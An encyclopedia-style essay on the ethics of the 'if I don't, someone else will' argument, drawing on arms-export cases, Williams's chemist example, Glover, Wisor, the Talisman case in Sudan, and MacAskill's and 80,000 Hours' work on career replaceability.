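# Doing a dangerous thing so that others do not: when it is permissible

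## The argument that someone else would do it

People who build weapons, arm violent governments or race to develop a hazardous technology often defend themselves by saying that if they refused, someone else would do the same thing or something worse. A related defence is that their dangerous act will stop others from doing the same. Moral philosophers ask when either claim, if true, makes it permissible to do what would normally be wrong.

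Politicians use the argument openly, most often about arms exports. In September 2014 the Hong Kong police fired tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. A British firm had supplied the gas with the British government's approval. Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point", since the police "could buy CS gas from the US". James Christensen quotes the remark in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) and calls this reasoning the inconsequence argument, the argument that the sale is permissible because it leaves the regime's victims no worse off than they would otherwise have been. Tony Blair apparently made a similar argument on 25 July 2002; *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, an essay on the website Butterflies and Wheels, cites the Mirror for his remark. A few months later, in *The Missing Link in Labour’s Foreign Policy*, a report from two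 British think tanks, Mepham and Eavis (2002) listed it first among the four arguments they thought the arms export lobby relied on.

### Four claims that sound alike

"Someone else would do it" can stand for several different claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Hammond argued that a person may do a harmful act because someone else would otherwise do it with the same results. This can be called the equal-actor argument. In his case, American tear gas would have hurt the protesters just as much.

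The worse-actor argument includes the further claim that the substitute would do more damage. An exporting government might say that a competitor would sell the same weapons and never raise human rights with the buyer. A chemist might take a job in a weapons laboratory to keep a more zealous candidate out of it. Wisor's *The moral problem of worse actors* is about this version.

An appeal to deterrence is a different argument, because it claims that the act will change what a rival chooses to do. A state that builds a bomb to deter its enemy from using one has not taken the enemy's place, since both may end up with bombs. A state that bombs an enemy's weapons plant claims to stop the enemy by force, whatever the enemy chooses. Nobody else was going to bomb the plant, so the state is not arguing that someone else would have done it.

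The four claims need different evidence. The equal-actor and worse-actor arguments require something like a single vacancy, such as one post, one contract or one command. The deterrence argument depends on how the rival reasons, and the force argument on what the rival will still be able to do afterwards. People who don't keep the claims separate can contradict themselves. For example, a government may say that its rival will build a weapon regardless, and also that building the weapon first will stop the rival from doing so. If the rival will build it regardless, the government can at most hope to stop the rival from using it.

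### What "justified" can mean

Consequentialists judge whether an act is right by comparing its outcome with the outcomes of the alternatives. Utilitarians, the best-known kind, measure outcomes by welfare. As Christensen observes, consequentialists struggle to condemn an act that makes no difference. If someone else would otherwise make an identical sale, the outcomes are the same. Butterflies and Wheels denies that consequentialists have this difficulty, arguing that for them an action with bad consequences is simply wrong, whoever else was waiting to do it. That gets the theory wrong, because it leaves out the comparison with what would happen otherwise.

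A utilitarian can still care who does the deed, but only because it may affect the consequences. Taliaferro (2017), answering a reader's question on the site AskPhilosophers, imagines two applicants for a job in which whoever is hired will unavoidably and unfairly injure somebody. If the person hired has a weak character, doing the injury may lead him to further injustices that the other applicant would not have committed.

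Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong because of what the agent does to someone, and can be wrong even when they lead to a better outcome. Many deontologists believe in side constraints, limits on what an agent may do to others that hold even when crossing them would lead to fewer such wrongs overall. In an example from the essay on Butterflies and Wheels, three young men come across an old man on his own, and one of them cannot be talked out of robbing him. If one of the other two robs him instead, hardly anyone would call the robber blameless. Christensen argues that if it can be wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, where the outcome is better, then it can also be wrong to do something that leaves the outcome the same.

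Deontologists still give some weight to the fact that someone else would do it. Christensen discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a soldier about to shoot twenty villagers offers to spare nineteen if a traveller, Jim, will shoot one. Many deontologists think Jim may do it. Most would probably change their minds if the soldier asked Jim to kill someone from a neighbouring village, whom the soldier had no plan to harm. So it seems to matter that the victim would have died anyway, but that does not seem to be enough to justify the killing. In a variation by Victor Tadros, the soldier means to kill only one villager, and will give Jim some jelly beans for doing it in his place. The villager is no worse off, but Tadros thinks Jim surely acts wrongly. If these judgements are right, the fact that the harm would have happened anyway can weaken an objection to an act without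 supplying a good reason to do it.

An act is permissible if the agent does no wrong by doing it, required if the agent would do wrong by not doing it, and excusable if it was wrong but the agent deserves little or no blame, perhaps because someone threatened to kill him. Torturers in repressive regimes could nearly always say that a colleague would have taken their place, and some of them faced punishment or death if they refused. The threat may soften our judgement of them, but it does not make torture permissible. People who say "someone else would have done it" often confuse these verdicts, claiming that the act was permissible but arguing that it was excusable.

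Excuses concern the agent, and judgements of agents can differ from judgements of their acts. Christensen describes an official who licenses an arms sale without looking at the evidence on whether it will make a difference. Had she looked, she would have found evidence that it would not, and in fact it does not. The sale is permissible, at least for anyone who thinks that harmless substitution makes it so, but there is still something wrong with how she behaved. In Christensen's reverse case, a seller sees strong evidence that no other supplier is offering the same weapons in the same quantity or at the same price, and sells anyway. It later turns out that others were. That sale was permissible given the facts but not given the evidence. Since people have to decide before they know the facts, the evidence is the better guide to what they should do.

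### The expected-harm test

A test on outcomes makes the worse-actor argument more exact. Let C be the harm if the agent acts and D the harm if the rival acts. Let q be the chance that the rival acts if the agent refuses, and r the chance that the rival acts even though the agent has acted. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If the agent refuses, the expected harm is qD. If the agent acts, it is C, which is certain, plus rD. Acting lowers expected harm only if

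C + rD < qD, or, rearranged, C < (q − r)D.

The difference q − r measures displacement, in which the agent's act prevents the rival's, so that one harmful act happens instead of two. Suppose C is 10 and D is 100, in any unit of harm.

| q | r | Expected harm if the agent refuses | Expected harm if the agent acts | Effect of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 50 less |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 60 | 65 | 5 more |
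| 0.6 | 0.7 | 60 | 80 | 20 more |

In every row the rival is ten times as harmful as the agent and more likely than not to act if the agent holds back. People who make the argument usually mention only these two facts, which do not settle the matter. With these numbers, the agent's act satisfies the inequality only if it lowers the rival's chance of acting from 0.6 to below 0.5. In the second row it lowers the chance only to 0.55, and the likely result is two harmful acts. In the third row r is higher than q, which means the agent's act provokes the rival and makes it more likely to go ahead. The right-hand side of the inequality is then negative, so no harmful act can satisfy it, however small the harm.

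Evidence that a rival is eager supports the argument less than it seems to. It raises q, the chance that the rival acts if the agent refrains, but it also raises r, the chance that the rival acts even if the agent does, because an eager rival will often go ahead anyway. If a laboratory has one vacancy and the agent takes it, r is close to zero, but if two states have separate weapons programmes, r may be nearly as high as q, or higher.

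The equal-actor argument fails this test. If C and D are equal, acting lowers expected harm only if q − r is greater than 1, which is impossible because q and r are probabilities. Acting and refusing tie only when the rival is certain to act if the agent refuses and certain not to if the agent acts. In every other case, acting has the higher expected harm. For example, if C and D are both 10, q is 0.9 and r is zero, refusing has an expected harm of 9 and acting has an expected harm of 10. Someone who has only the equal-actor argument must therefore find some other good in the act to offset the extra harm. Christensen assumes that the sales he discusses add no good beyond what would have happened without them, and on that assumption even a small extra harm is enough to make them wrong.

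### What the test takes for granted

Adding the two harms together, as the inequality does, is often inaccurate because one harm can change the size of the other. If one load of toxic waste is enough to ruin a river, a second load adds little, and C + rD overstates the damage. In an arms market, C + rD can understate the damage, because the agent's entry as a new supplier may lower prices and let a regime afford more weapons, which increases D. A single total also does not show who suffers, and the agent may harm different people from those the rival would have harmed.

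Christensen's main objection to the inconsequence argument is that substitution leaves one harm in place. When a foreign government arms a regime, the regime's victims may reasonably conclude that the government does not care what happens to them, and the insult makes their lives worse. Christensen calls this an expressed harm and argues that it adds to the damage from the weapons, which the regime would have got from one seller or another. It seems less clear that this harm is always additional, because a substitute seller might insult the same victims just as badly. It at least belongs in the estimates of C and D, and people who count only weapons will leave it out.

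The other large assumption is that someone can know q and r. Lazar and Graham (2021) note that decision theorists speak of risk when a choice comes with sharp probabilities and of uncertainty when it does not. Most real cases look like uncertainty. To show that a sale will make no difference, an arms exporter has to know more than that other suppliers exist. Christensen writes that it also matters how much the buyer wants and when, whether the other suppliers can meet that demand in time, whether their governments might refuse or revoke a licence, and what they charge. If Britain sells to Bahrain more cheaply than the United States would, the Bahraini government may spend the savings on more weapons. In July 2015 Britain issued an open licence for the sale of tear gas and other riot-control equipment to Hong Kong. The licence set no limit on quantity, so the British government did not know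 how much it had allowed its firms to sell and could hardly claim to know that the sales would make no difference.

Christensen would start from the opposite presumption. He thinks officials should expect a sale to make things worse until the details of a case prove otherwise. People buy weapons to affect others, and they usually choose a particular supplier because it is cheaper or better than the rest.

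The agent can still use the test without exact figures. With C at 10 and D at 100, the agent needs only to be confident that q exceeds r by more than 0.1. If q is between 0.5 and 0.7 and r is at most 0.3, the gap is at least 0.2 and acting passes the test. If r might be as high as 0.6, the evidence does not settle whether acting passes. The estimates of harm can also be badly wrong. According to Mepham and Eavis, Britain armed Iraq in the 1980s on the ground that the Iranian regime was worse, and in 1991 British forces went to war against Iraq.

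An agent may also be able to change q. The test compares only acting and refusing, but a government can try to make the substitute less willing. Mepham and Eavis describe "if we don't, others will" as a Dutch auction of ethical values, in which sellers compete by lowering their standards, and they would answer it with common export rules. Their example is the European Union's Code of Conduct on Arms Exports, which Britain helped to bring about and which was intended partly to protect stricter exporters from laxer ones. An agent who could lower q by agreement, but acts because q is high, has skipped an option that may be better than both acting and refusing.

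### What the test leaves open

Even if the numbers are sound and acting would reduce harm overall, a deontologist may still say that a side constraint forbids it. Christensen, in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, holds that a state which arms an oppressive regime becomes complicit in the regime's crimes, and so fails in a duty it owes the victims. Mepham and Eavis point out that the British government does not accept "others will sell it anyway" as a reason to sell drugs or child pornography. Moderate deontologists, who think that constraints give way when enough is at stake, would want to know how much harm acting would prevent, while absolutists would apply the constraint regardless of the amount.

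The calculation also leaves out intention. Christensen contrasts an exporter that sells to brutal regimes only when it expects the sale to make no difference with one that sells regardless. On a given day, both may ship the same shells to the same army, with C, D, q and r identical. Philosophers disagree about whether the exporters' different intentions make one sale permissible and the other wrong, or only affect how we should judge the sellers.

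An agent who acts permissibly may still owe something to the people harmed. In the first row of the table, the agent does 10 units of harm to avoid an expected 60. Perhaps the agent owes nothing to those who would have suffered at least as much at the rival's hands. But if the rival would have left them alone, it is much harder to believe that the reduction in total expected harm cancels any claim they have to an apology or compensation.

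## A chemist offered a weapons job

The worse-actor argument is hardest to dismiss when there is one post to fill and the agent knows who will fill it if he refuses. Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, described such a case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work, partly because his poor health rules out many jobs. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to use his influence to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept, because he opposes such warfare.

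The older man is not too keen on it himself, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. That zeal alarms him, which is partly why he wants George to have the post. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

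Williams thinks utilitarians must consider it obvious that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. He disputes none of the facts but argues that this answer is wrong. But he admits that examples like this one arbitrarily limit what the agent can do.

### Responsibility for what other people do

Suppose George knows that refusing the job will lead to a worse outcome than taking it. Because consequentialists judge by outcomes alone, they must hold him responsible for the worse outcome if he refuses, even though another chemist would do the work. Williams calls this negative responsibility, the idea that a person is just as responsible for what he allows or fails to prevent as for what he does himself.

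Williams sees this as an extreme form of impartiality and thinks that is part of its appeal. Most people accept that "it's me" is not a moral reason for a benefit to go to me rather than someone else. Consequentialists apply the same thought to producing outcomes, so "it's me who would be making the weapons" is not a moral reason either.

Williams agrees that a person who refused to act may in some sense be responsible for an outcome they could have prevented, but he denies that they made it happen. He makes this point about Jim's choice over the captive villagers, but it also applies to George. The other chemist's research would follow from George's refusal only in the sense that it would not have happened if George had accepted. George would not be acting through the other chemist, who would be taking an opportunity to pursue his own plans. Williams suggests considering instead how the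 other man's plans affect George's decision. On the utilitarian view, George's duty depends on those plans. If the zealous chemist had wanted to be a dentist, and nobody else had applied, a utilitarian would have had no such reason to press George to take the job.

A utilitarian can agree that the zealous chemist is fully to blame for his own research and still say that George ought to keep him out of the laboratory, because blaming one person does not relieve another of responsibility. So Williams needs to show why it should matter so much to George that he would be the one doing the work.

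### Integrity

His answer is about George's integrity, which roughly means that a person's actions come from the convictions and attachments he takes most seriously. Everyone has what Williams calls projects, from getting enough to eat to supporting a cause, and one of his examples is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. He calls the projects people identify with most deeply their commitments. Utilitarians have good reason to want people to have commitments, because the aim of making people happy would be empty if nobody cared about anything else, and committed people may well be happier than the rest.

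The utilitarian tells George that the calculation already includes his opposition to chemical weapons, as one source of satisfaction among many, and that other considerations outweigh it. Williams thinks it absurd to expect a man to set aside a conviction around which he has built his life because other people's projects have changed the result. He calls the demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

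Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong for George and probably right for Jim, and he does not claim that integrity settles every case. He leaves open what explains the difference. One possibility he raises is that the prisoners are actual people in front of Jim, while other victims may be hypothetical, in the future, or somewhere else. The people George's laboratory might one day harm are like that. If they were as certain to die as the prisoners, it is not clear that Williams would still take George's side.

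Other philosophers have questioned whether refusing would preserve George's integrity. Scott Wisor, whose article on worse actors was mentioned in the previous section, points out that George also has commitments to his wife and children. If he refuses, his family suffers and the laboratory develops worse weapons, and Wisor doubts that anyone would then call him a model of integrity. William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, grants Williams's verdict on George for the sake of argument but thinks that many similar commitments rest on a mistake. Someone who refuses to work for an oil company because she cares about the climate may be able to do more for the climate by taking the job, keeping out a less scrupulous engineer and giving away her salary. MacAskill's historical example is Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept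 it to fund Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by resigning.

MacAskill's reply works against someone committed to a result. If George only wants less chemical warfare, he may be mistaken about what his commitment requires. But if he is committed to not making poison gas, he isn't mistaken, because taking the job would mean making the gas.

### The charge of self-indulgence

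If others will suffer because George refuses the job, he may seem to care more about keeping his own hands clean than about their suffering. Williams discusses this charge, which he calls "self-indulgent squeamishness", mainly in connection with Jim. He replies that the critic is asking the agent to treat his reluctance as an unpleasant experience, like nausea, which will count for almost nothing against other people's suffering. But George is reluctant because he thinks the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish does not settle whether he is right.

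Jonathan Glover, then a philosopher at Oxford, pressed the charge again in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He calls the refusal to take part, whatever the result, the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that a brave man may have to let lies come into the world, and even rule it, but need not help them along. People who accept the principle need not believe in absolute prohibitions. They can judge an outcome bad because of its effects on people and refuse to be the one who produces it. Glover objects that other people will probably suffer as a result of the refusal.

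Glover also doubts Williams's reply. A person can overrule a moral feeling without losing his integrity. Someone may feel revulsion at experiments on animals, then think about their medical value and decide that the first reaction was excessive. Moral feelings are also hard to tell from other feelings. An atheist whose parents took him to church every week may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday, and the guilt may feel exactly like a believer's. Finally, Glover thinks the Solzhenitsyn principle depends on a doctrine he is suspicious of, that it is worse to cause a harm deliberately than to deliberately let the same harm happen.

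Williams can accept the first two points, since he says only that people should try to understand such feelings before deciding, not that the feelings are always right. The two philosophers disagree on the last point. Williams thinks the line between acting and failing to act is too unclear to settle cases like these, so he tries to rely on the difference between a person's own projects and someone else's. Glover's paper gives little reason to reject that distinction, but Williams says little about how much it should count.

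Glover thinks some people defend the Solzhenitsyn principle because they admire those who live by it. If George said that he could not bring himself to make nerve gas, he would be showing a trait worth having, even if it led him to the wrong decision. If he said that he had read an article by Williams and wished to preserve his integrity, Glover would be much less impressed. Glover retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire, whose only good deed was to give a beggar an onion. Her guardian angel holds the onion out to her and begins to pull her out. Other sinners catch hold of her, and she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion. The onion breaks and she falls back.

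### What taking the job would change

Glover rejects the Solzhenitsyn principle but does not conclude that scientists should take weapons jobs. As a consequentialist, he finds the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" hard to answer, but he also sees that accepting it too quickly would excuse a great deal, since even a contract killer could use it.

Glover distinguishes this argument from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, troubled by their consciences, they each take one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm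 and not as zero, which he calls the principle of divisibility. The principle applies to a chemist who says that he is only one of a thousand people on the project, but not to George, because a bandit who stayed at home would not save the villagers a single bean if another bandit took his place.

Glover also doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if every scientist did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the question has to include the relevant facts about George's situation. It then becomes what would happen if all suitably qualified scientists took such jobs whenever someone equally qualified would otherwise take them, and the answer is the same as for George alone. Leaving those facts out may produce disastrous advice. A government that ignored how its rivals would react might disarm, and its country might be destroyed because no other country disarmed.

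Glover puts more trust in side effects. If George takes the job, his rival will have to work somewhere else, and if the rival cares little about being useful, it will be partly luck whether his work does any good. If George refuses, he can look for useful research himself. Colleagues who respect George may think better of weapons research if he joins in, while a refusal on principle may discredit it a little. If he refuses, he could also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

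Glover also worries about what the job would do to the scientist. If he works as slowly as he can without getting sacked, he will have to deceive his colleagues every day, and Glover doubts that he could keep the habit out of the rest of his life. He might feel disgusted with himself even if he still believed his reasons were good. Since people need some self-respect to behave morally, the disgust could undermine the whole plan. This is a serious problem for the worse-actor argument, because George's main advantage over his rival is that he would be less productive, and that advantage shrinks the harder he works.

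Williams had already considered side effects and did not think they would change the utilitarian's answer. He argued that George is too obscure to set much of an example, and that a consistent utilitarian should not give much weight to guilt about doing what utilitarians think right. He also noticed that people ask for less evidence of a side effect when it supports the respectable conclusion. Glover concedes part of this. Bertrand Russell's refusal might have made a great difference, but most scientists lack his influence. If a scientist has little influence, a large family to support and hardly any prospect of other work, Glover accepts that the side effects may not be enough to rule out taking the job. George is nearly in that position, so on Glover's approach he may well be right to accept.

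Some side effects grow because the number of people doing something affects whether others do it, and their choices affect others again. Glover calls this a spiral, as when falling confidence in a currency makes more people sell it. If many scientists began to turn down weapons work, each refusal might make the next one easier. But, as Glover admits, nobody can say in advance when a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

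### When the replacement is worse

Wisor's *The moral problem of worse actors* appeared in 2014. He thought that philosophers had mostly used cases like George's to score points in other debates, and he wanted to treat the problem in its own right. For him an agent, A, faces it when all of these conditions hold:

- A is a morally average or better-than-average agent who, other things being equal, ought not to do the act.
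- B is a below-average agent who intends to do the act if A does not.
- The consequences of B's doing it are much worse than the consequences of A's doing it.
- A can easily and reliably foresee both what B intends and how much worse the consequences would be.
- Only one agent can do the act at any given time.

Wisor's conditions exclude replacements who would do no more harm than A. They also exclude wars in which every additional arms dealer adds to the killing, and cases like the ruined river, where any one of hundreds of companies could do all the damage. The remaining case passes the expected-harm test by definition, so the question is whether passing it is enough to make the act permissible.

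Besides George, Wisor gives the example of Captain Responsible, who is ordered to raid a village that he believes poses no grave threat. A handful of people will die if he leads the raid, but hundreds will die if he refuses, because Captain Reckless will lead it instead. Wisor also suggests that the United States may sell arms to a government that abuses human rights because Russia or another exporter would otherwise do so. He calls this the weakest of his examples, since it is hard to know how much influence a seller has over a buyer. It is also weak because several countries can arm the same government at once, in which case the fifth condition fails.

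Wisor tests two simple answers with extreme cases. Absolute deontologists, as he describes them, hold that what others will foreseeably do if we refuse is irrelevant to what we should do. He asks them to suppose that George's refusal leads to a new chemical weapon that kills many hundreds of millions of people, and he thinks it counts heavily against a moral theory if it gives those deaths no weight. Absolute consequentialists think an act is unobjectionable whenever it has the best overall results. Wisor asks them to imagine an officer whose unit is about to massacre 1,000 innocent villagers. If he leads the attack, 1,000 people will die. If he refuses, his second in command will lead it, the same number will die and one other person will have a finger broken. A consequentialist would have to say the officer is obliged to commit genocide to spare someone a broken finger, which Wisor thinks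 refutes the view. For anyone who thinks a broken finger is too trivial to count, he offers a version in which one additional person dies.

Wisor does not expect either argument to convert a firm believer. A consequentialist could reply that our horror at the officer comes from real massacres, in which nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise. An absolutist could reply that the other chemist, not George, would be responsible for the hundreds of millions of deaths. But few people will be comfortable with both replies. If both arguments succeed, preventing a worse actor's harm is sometimes a good enough reason to do the act and sometimes not. They leave open where the line falls between a broken finger and hundreds of millions of deaths.

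Wisor holds a form of moderate deontology, though he calls it moderate pluralism. On this view, it becomes more permissible for A to act as the difference between the two sets of consequences grows, and A may be obliged to act if the difference is large enough. Wisor doesn't specify how large the difference must be for acting to become permissible or obligatory, and he admits that he has no procedure for working it out. Captain Responsible, who would save hundreds of people, seems to be permitted to act. George's case is harder to judge because Williams tells us only that the other chemist is likely to be more zealous, not whether anyone would ever use the weapons.

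### Duties that remain

Wisor calls such an act morally objectionable even when it is permissible or obligatory, because the reasons against it remain even when they are outweighed. He contrasts it with self-defence, in which the attacker has lost the right not to be harmed, so the usual objection to violence no longer applies. The villagers who die in Captain Responsible's raid have not lost that right. So whoever acts in the place of someone worse takes on further duties, which Wisor thinks also help to distinguish a sincere use of the argument from an excuse.

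A sincere agent does not habitually justify taking part in harm by saying that someone else would do worse. If George keeps accepting promotions and bonuses and then moves to a company that makes even worse weapons, nobody should believe that he takes the wrongness of mass killing seriously. An oil company may still have integrity if it reluctantly stays in one or two countries with terrible governments, but not if it signs contracts with every such government and always claims that some unnamed competitor would be worse. Wisor allows that a decent person could in principle face the choice repeatedly and be right to act each time, but he thinks outsiders would have good reason to doubt it.

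The agent should also say openly that the act is bad and that he would prefer a world in which nobody did it. Wisor calls this expressive responsibility. He thinks it is useful because, if George tells his friends that he hates the work and is doing it for his family, they can later check whether he is working slowly and supporting efforts to ban chemical weapons. But George could hardly expect to keep his job if he announced that he planned to work slowly. He would have to deceive his employer while being frank with his friends, which brings back Glover's worry about dishonesty.

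What Wisor calls regulatory responsibility is partly about how the agent does the act. Captain Responsible must keep casualties as low as he can and control his soldiers, and an employee may even have to undermine the project from within. It is also about making such choices rarer. If a state outlaws the production of chemical weapons, its chemists no longer have to wonder who would take the job if they refused. Where governments cannot all agree, Wisor suggests that a group of them could adopt a rule and impose sanctions on countries that do not follow it. A state with important financial markets could act alone by requiring foreign companies that list their shares there to follow its rules.

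Finally, those who act owe compensation to the people they harm. George might have to give part of his salary to organisations that help survivors of war, and Captain Responsible must ensure that he or the army compensates the villagers. Wisor appeals to two common grounds for compensation: causing a harm and benefiting from it. These fit an oil company well, since it makes a profit, but they fit the captain less well because he gains nothing and the villagers as a group are much better off than they would have been under Captain Reckless. Perhaps the army that ordered the raid should pay.

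People who refuse may owe something too. If a company leaves a country on moral grounds and a worse one takes over, Wisor thinks the company that left may owe some compensation to the people its departure harmed, though less than a company that stays would owe. Other companies that could have moved in and kept the worse one out owe nothing, because they had no particular connection with the victims.

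### Exceptions, uncertainty and incentives

If a large enough difference in consequences can make a terrible act obligatory, decent people might be obliged to commit atrocities. Wisor therefore makes an exception for acts that are *mala in se* (wrong in themselves). Morality cannot require a decent person to do them, so good consequences can at most make them permissible. A critic may say that this undermines the whole position, since if good consequences can never make such an act obligatory, it is not obvious why they should make it permissible. Wisor answers that reasons against an act can be strong enough to remove the obligation without being strong enough to forbid it. That is coherent, and it protects someone who refuses, but not the victims of someone who accepts. It also leaves open whether a decent officer may sometimes lead a massacre.

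Critics may also object that nobody can be sure what a replacement would do. Wisor replies that all choices have uncertain consequences, and that the sensible response is to give the worse actor less weight as the evidence gets weaker. Suppose the United States is considering whether to stop supporting an abusive government, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that another backer will step in, abandon promising peace talks and so prolong the war for years or even decades. Wisor thinks this danger should still count. If there can be only one backer, American support would lower expected harm only if the other backer would do more than two and a half times as much damage. The example also departs from Wisor's own definition, which requires that the first actor can reliably foresee what the replacement will do.

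The argument might also give people a reason to look for worse actors, or even to encourage them. An arms exporter that needs an excuse would benefit from having an unscrupulous competitor. Wisor is not very worried, because exporters already use this excuse and his further duties would make it harder to use. But those duties burden only the exporters who carry them out, and the exporters who cause most concern are the least likely to do so.

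Wisor says his view should not be promoted if publicising it would make decent people too ready to do terrible things. But he thinks open debate will usually do more good, and he does not want the view kept secret from the public while an elite acts on it. Glover is less troubled by secrecy. He sees nothing inconsistent in a morality that sometimes tells people to follow it privately, provided they do not have to deceive others too often.

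### Talisman in Sudan

Wisor's best real example is Talisman, a Canadian oil company. In the late 1990s and early 2000s it was a minority partner in the Greater Nile Petroleum Operating Company, a consortium producing oil in Sudan. The consortium had a poor record on security, labour and the environment. It also provided a great deal of revenue to the Sudanese government, which used it to continue a war against rebels in the south. Millions of people died or lost their homes in the wider conflict. Under heavy pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman eventually sold its stake to India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation (ONGC).

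Wisor thinks the sale probably made things worse. ONGC was less sensitive than Talisman to criticism from human rights groups, and less likely to improve the consortium's practices or spend money on local communities. The Canadian government, which had regularly raised human rights with the Sudanese government, lost influence when Talisman left. The Indian government gained influence and was unlikely to raise the subject.

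The case fits Wisor's conditions fairly well, since only one company can own a given stake and we know who bought this one. But it supports only a limited conclusion, because Wisor compares what the two owners were likely to do and does not show how much more harm people in Sudan suffered after the sale. The main objection to Talisman was that oil money paid for the war, and as a minority partner it could not have stopped the money by staying. It could only have put some pressure on its partners and the government. If that pressure had little effect, ONGC was closer to an equal actor than to a worse one.

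Talisman also had more choices than staying or leaving. A company that stays can improve its security and labour practices and press the government on human rights. One that leaves can attach human rights conditions to its choice of buyer, condemn the government publicly and call for stronger sanctions. Wisor accepts this but argues that the company still faces a binary choice, because it either provides revenue to the government or does not. That is true, but the way a company leaves can affect whether a worse actor replaces it.

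Wisor concludes that the anti-apartheid model no longer works for campaigns like the one over Sudan. Activists who demanded that companies leave South Africa under apartheid could hope to reach most of the countries from which investment might come. Nearly 200 American companies left, taking more than a billion dollars in capital. Campaigners over Sudan would have had to persuade companies or governments in China, India, Malaysia, Qatar and Kuwait as well.

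People have also wrongly claimed that others would take their place. When Parliament debated the slave trade, opponents of abolition argued that other nations would increase their trade if Britain stopped. As Wisor recounts, the prime minister, William Pitt, replied that they could not, because the French were busy with a rebellion in their colony of Saint-Domingue and the other countries lacked the capital. Pitt also asked how such a great evil could ever end if every nation waited for the whole world to agree.

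### Whether a replacement will come

Most people who take a questionable job have no one like George's older colleague to tell them who else would take it, so they have to infer this from the labour market. MacAskill makes that inference in his article on careers, starting with jobs that do good. Suppose a charity worker saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she had turned hers down, the charity would have hired someone else, who might have saved nine. In that case, her taking the job saves only one additional life a week.

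MacAskill applies the same reasoning to careers that many people think harmful. If an altruistic engineer takes a job at a petrochemical company, the company will probably emit no more carbon dioxide than if it had hired someone else, and she can give much of her salary to charity. He argues that this leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. He admits that other careers can make some people worse off. A wheat speculator may do no more harm than her replacement would have done, but she will make different trades and so harm different people. MacAskill thinks her career can still be justified if she does less harm than her replacement would have done, or if her donations do much more good than her trades do harm, since she does not intend the harm. He does not defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

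His example of someone who was right to take a bad job is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that supplied the German army and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. This shows that working for an evil organisation is not always wrong, but it only weakly supports the ordinary use of replaceability. Most people who say that someone else would do their job mean that their presence changes nothing, whereas Schindler took great trouble to make sure that his presence changed the result.

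In its early days, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that MacAskill helped to found, sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically close to zero. It used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it called that picture misleadingly simple and apologised, partly because it feared that the argument had discouraged some people from joining organisations where they could have done a lot of good. It still held that someone's true impact is smaller than it looks. But nobody knew how much smaller, and a job that appears to do a lot of harm would still do a lot if its true impact were half as large.

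80,000 Hours gave several reasons for doubt, which also apply to George. An employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary and leave the job empty. The person who gets a job is usually the strongest candidate, and many organisations say that the next best is much weaker. A good chemist in a weapons laboratory may therefore do more damage than the person he displaces. George may be an exception, since he would get the post through a friend's influence and has no enthusiasm for it.

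If George takes the job, his zealous contemporary will still be looking for work as a chemist and may find it in another weapons laboratory. George would then have changed only where the man does weapons research. The more vacancies there are in weapons laboratories, the less George achieves by filling one, even though only one person can hold each post.

These are reasons for uncertainty, and 80,000 Hours did not claim to know how often employers hire someone else when a candidate turns them down. It recommended investigating each case, for example by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire you. It also warned against ignoring direct harm even when a replacement is certain. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim just before he does. Taking a harmful job can also damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to take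 similar jobs, much as Glover had argued forty years earlier.

### How replaceability affects judgements of responsibility

Psychologists have studied whether people hold someone less responsible when others could have taken his place. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) proposed the counterfactual replacement model, which simulates what would have happened if someone else had had to take a person's place and estimates the probability that the outcome would have been different. The model predicts that the higher this probability is, the more responsible people will hold the person.

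In their example, a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together in a village with four carpenters, four blacksmiths and two tailors, any of whom might be unavailable. All three are needed and all do their part. But only one other tailor could have stepped in, compared with three other carpenters and three other blacksmiths, so the model predicts that people will give the tailor more of the credit.

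Wu and Gerstenberg ran three experiments. In the first they varied the number of possible replacements, and in the second they also looked at how likely a replacement was to be available. In the third they added the chance that the original person would need replacing. Each experiment had a version with people and a version with physical objects that had the same causal structure. The model fit participants' judgements well, and better than models that used only what actually happened.

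So people do seem to treat replaceability as relevant to responsibility. This only partly supports George's older colleague, because people were judging causal responsibility for a success. Wu and Gerstenberg distinguish this from moral responsibility, which also depends on a person's character and intentions. Someone might give the carpenter less credit because others could have done his work, but still not blame a torturer any less because others were waiting to take his place.

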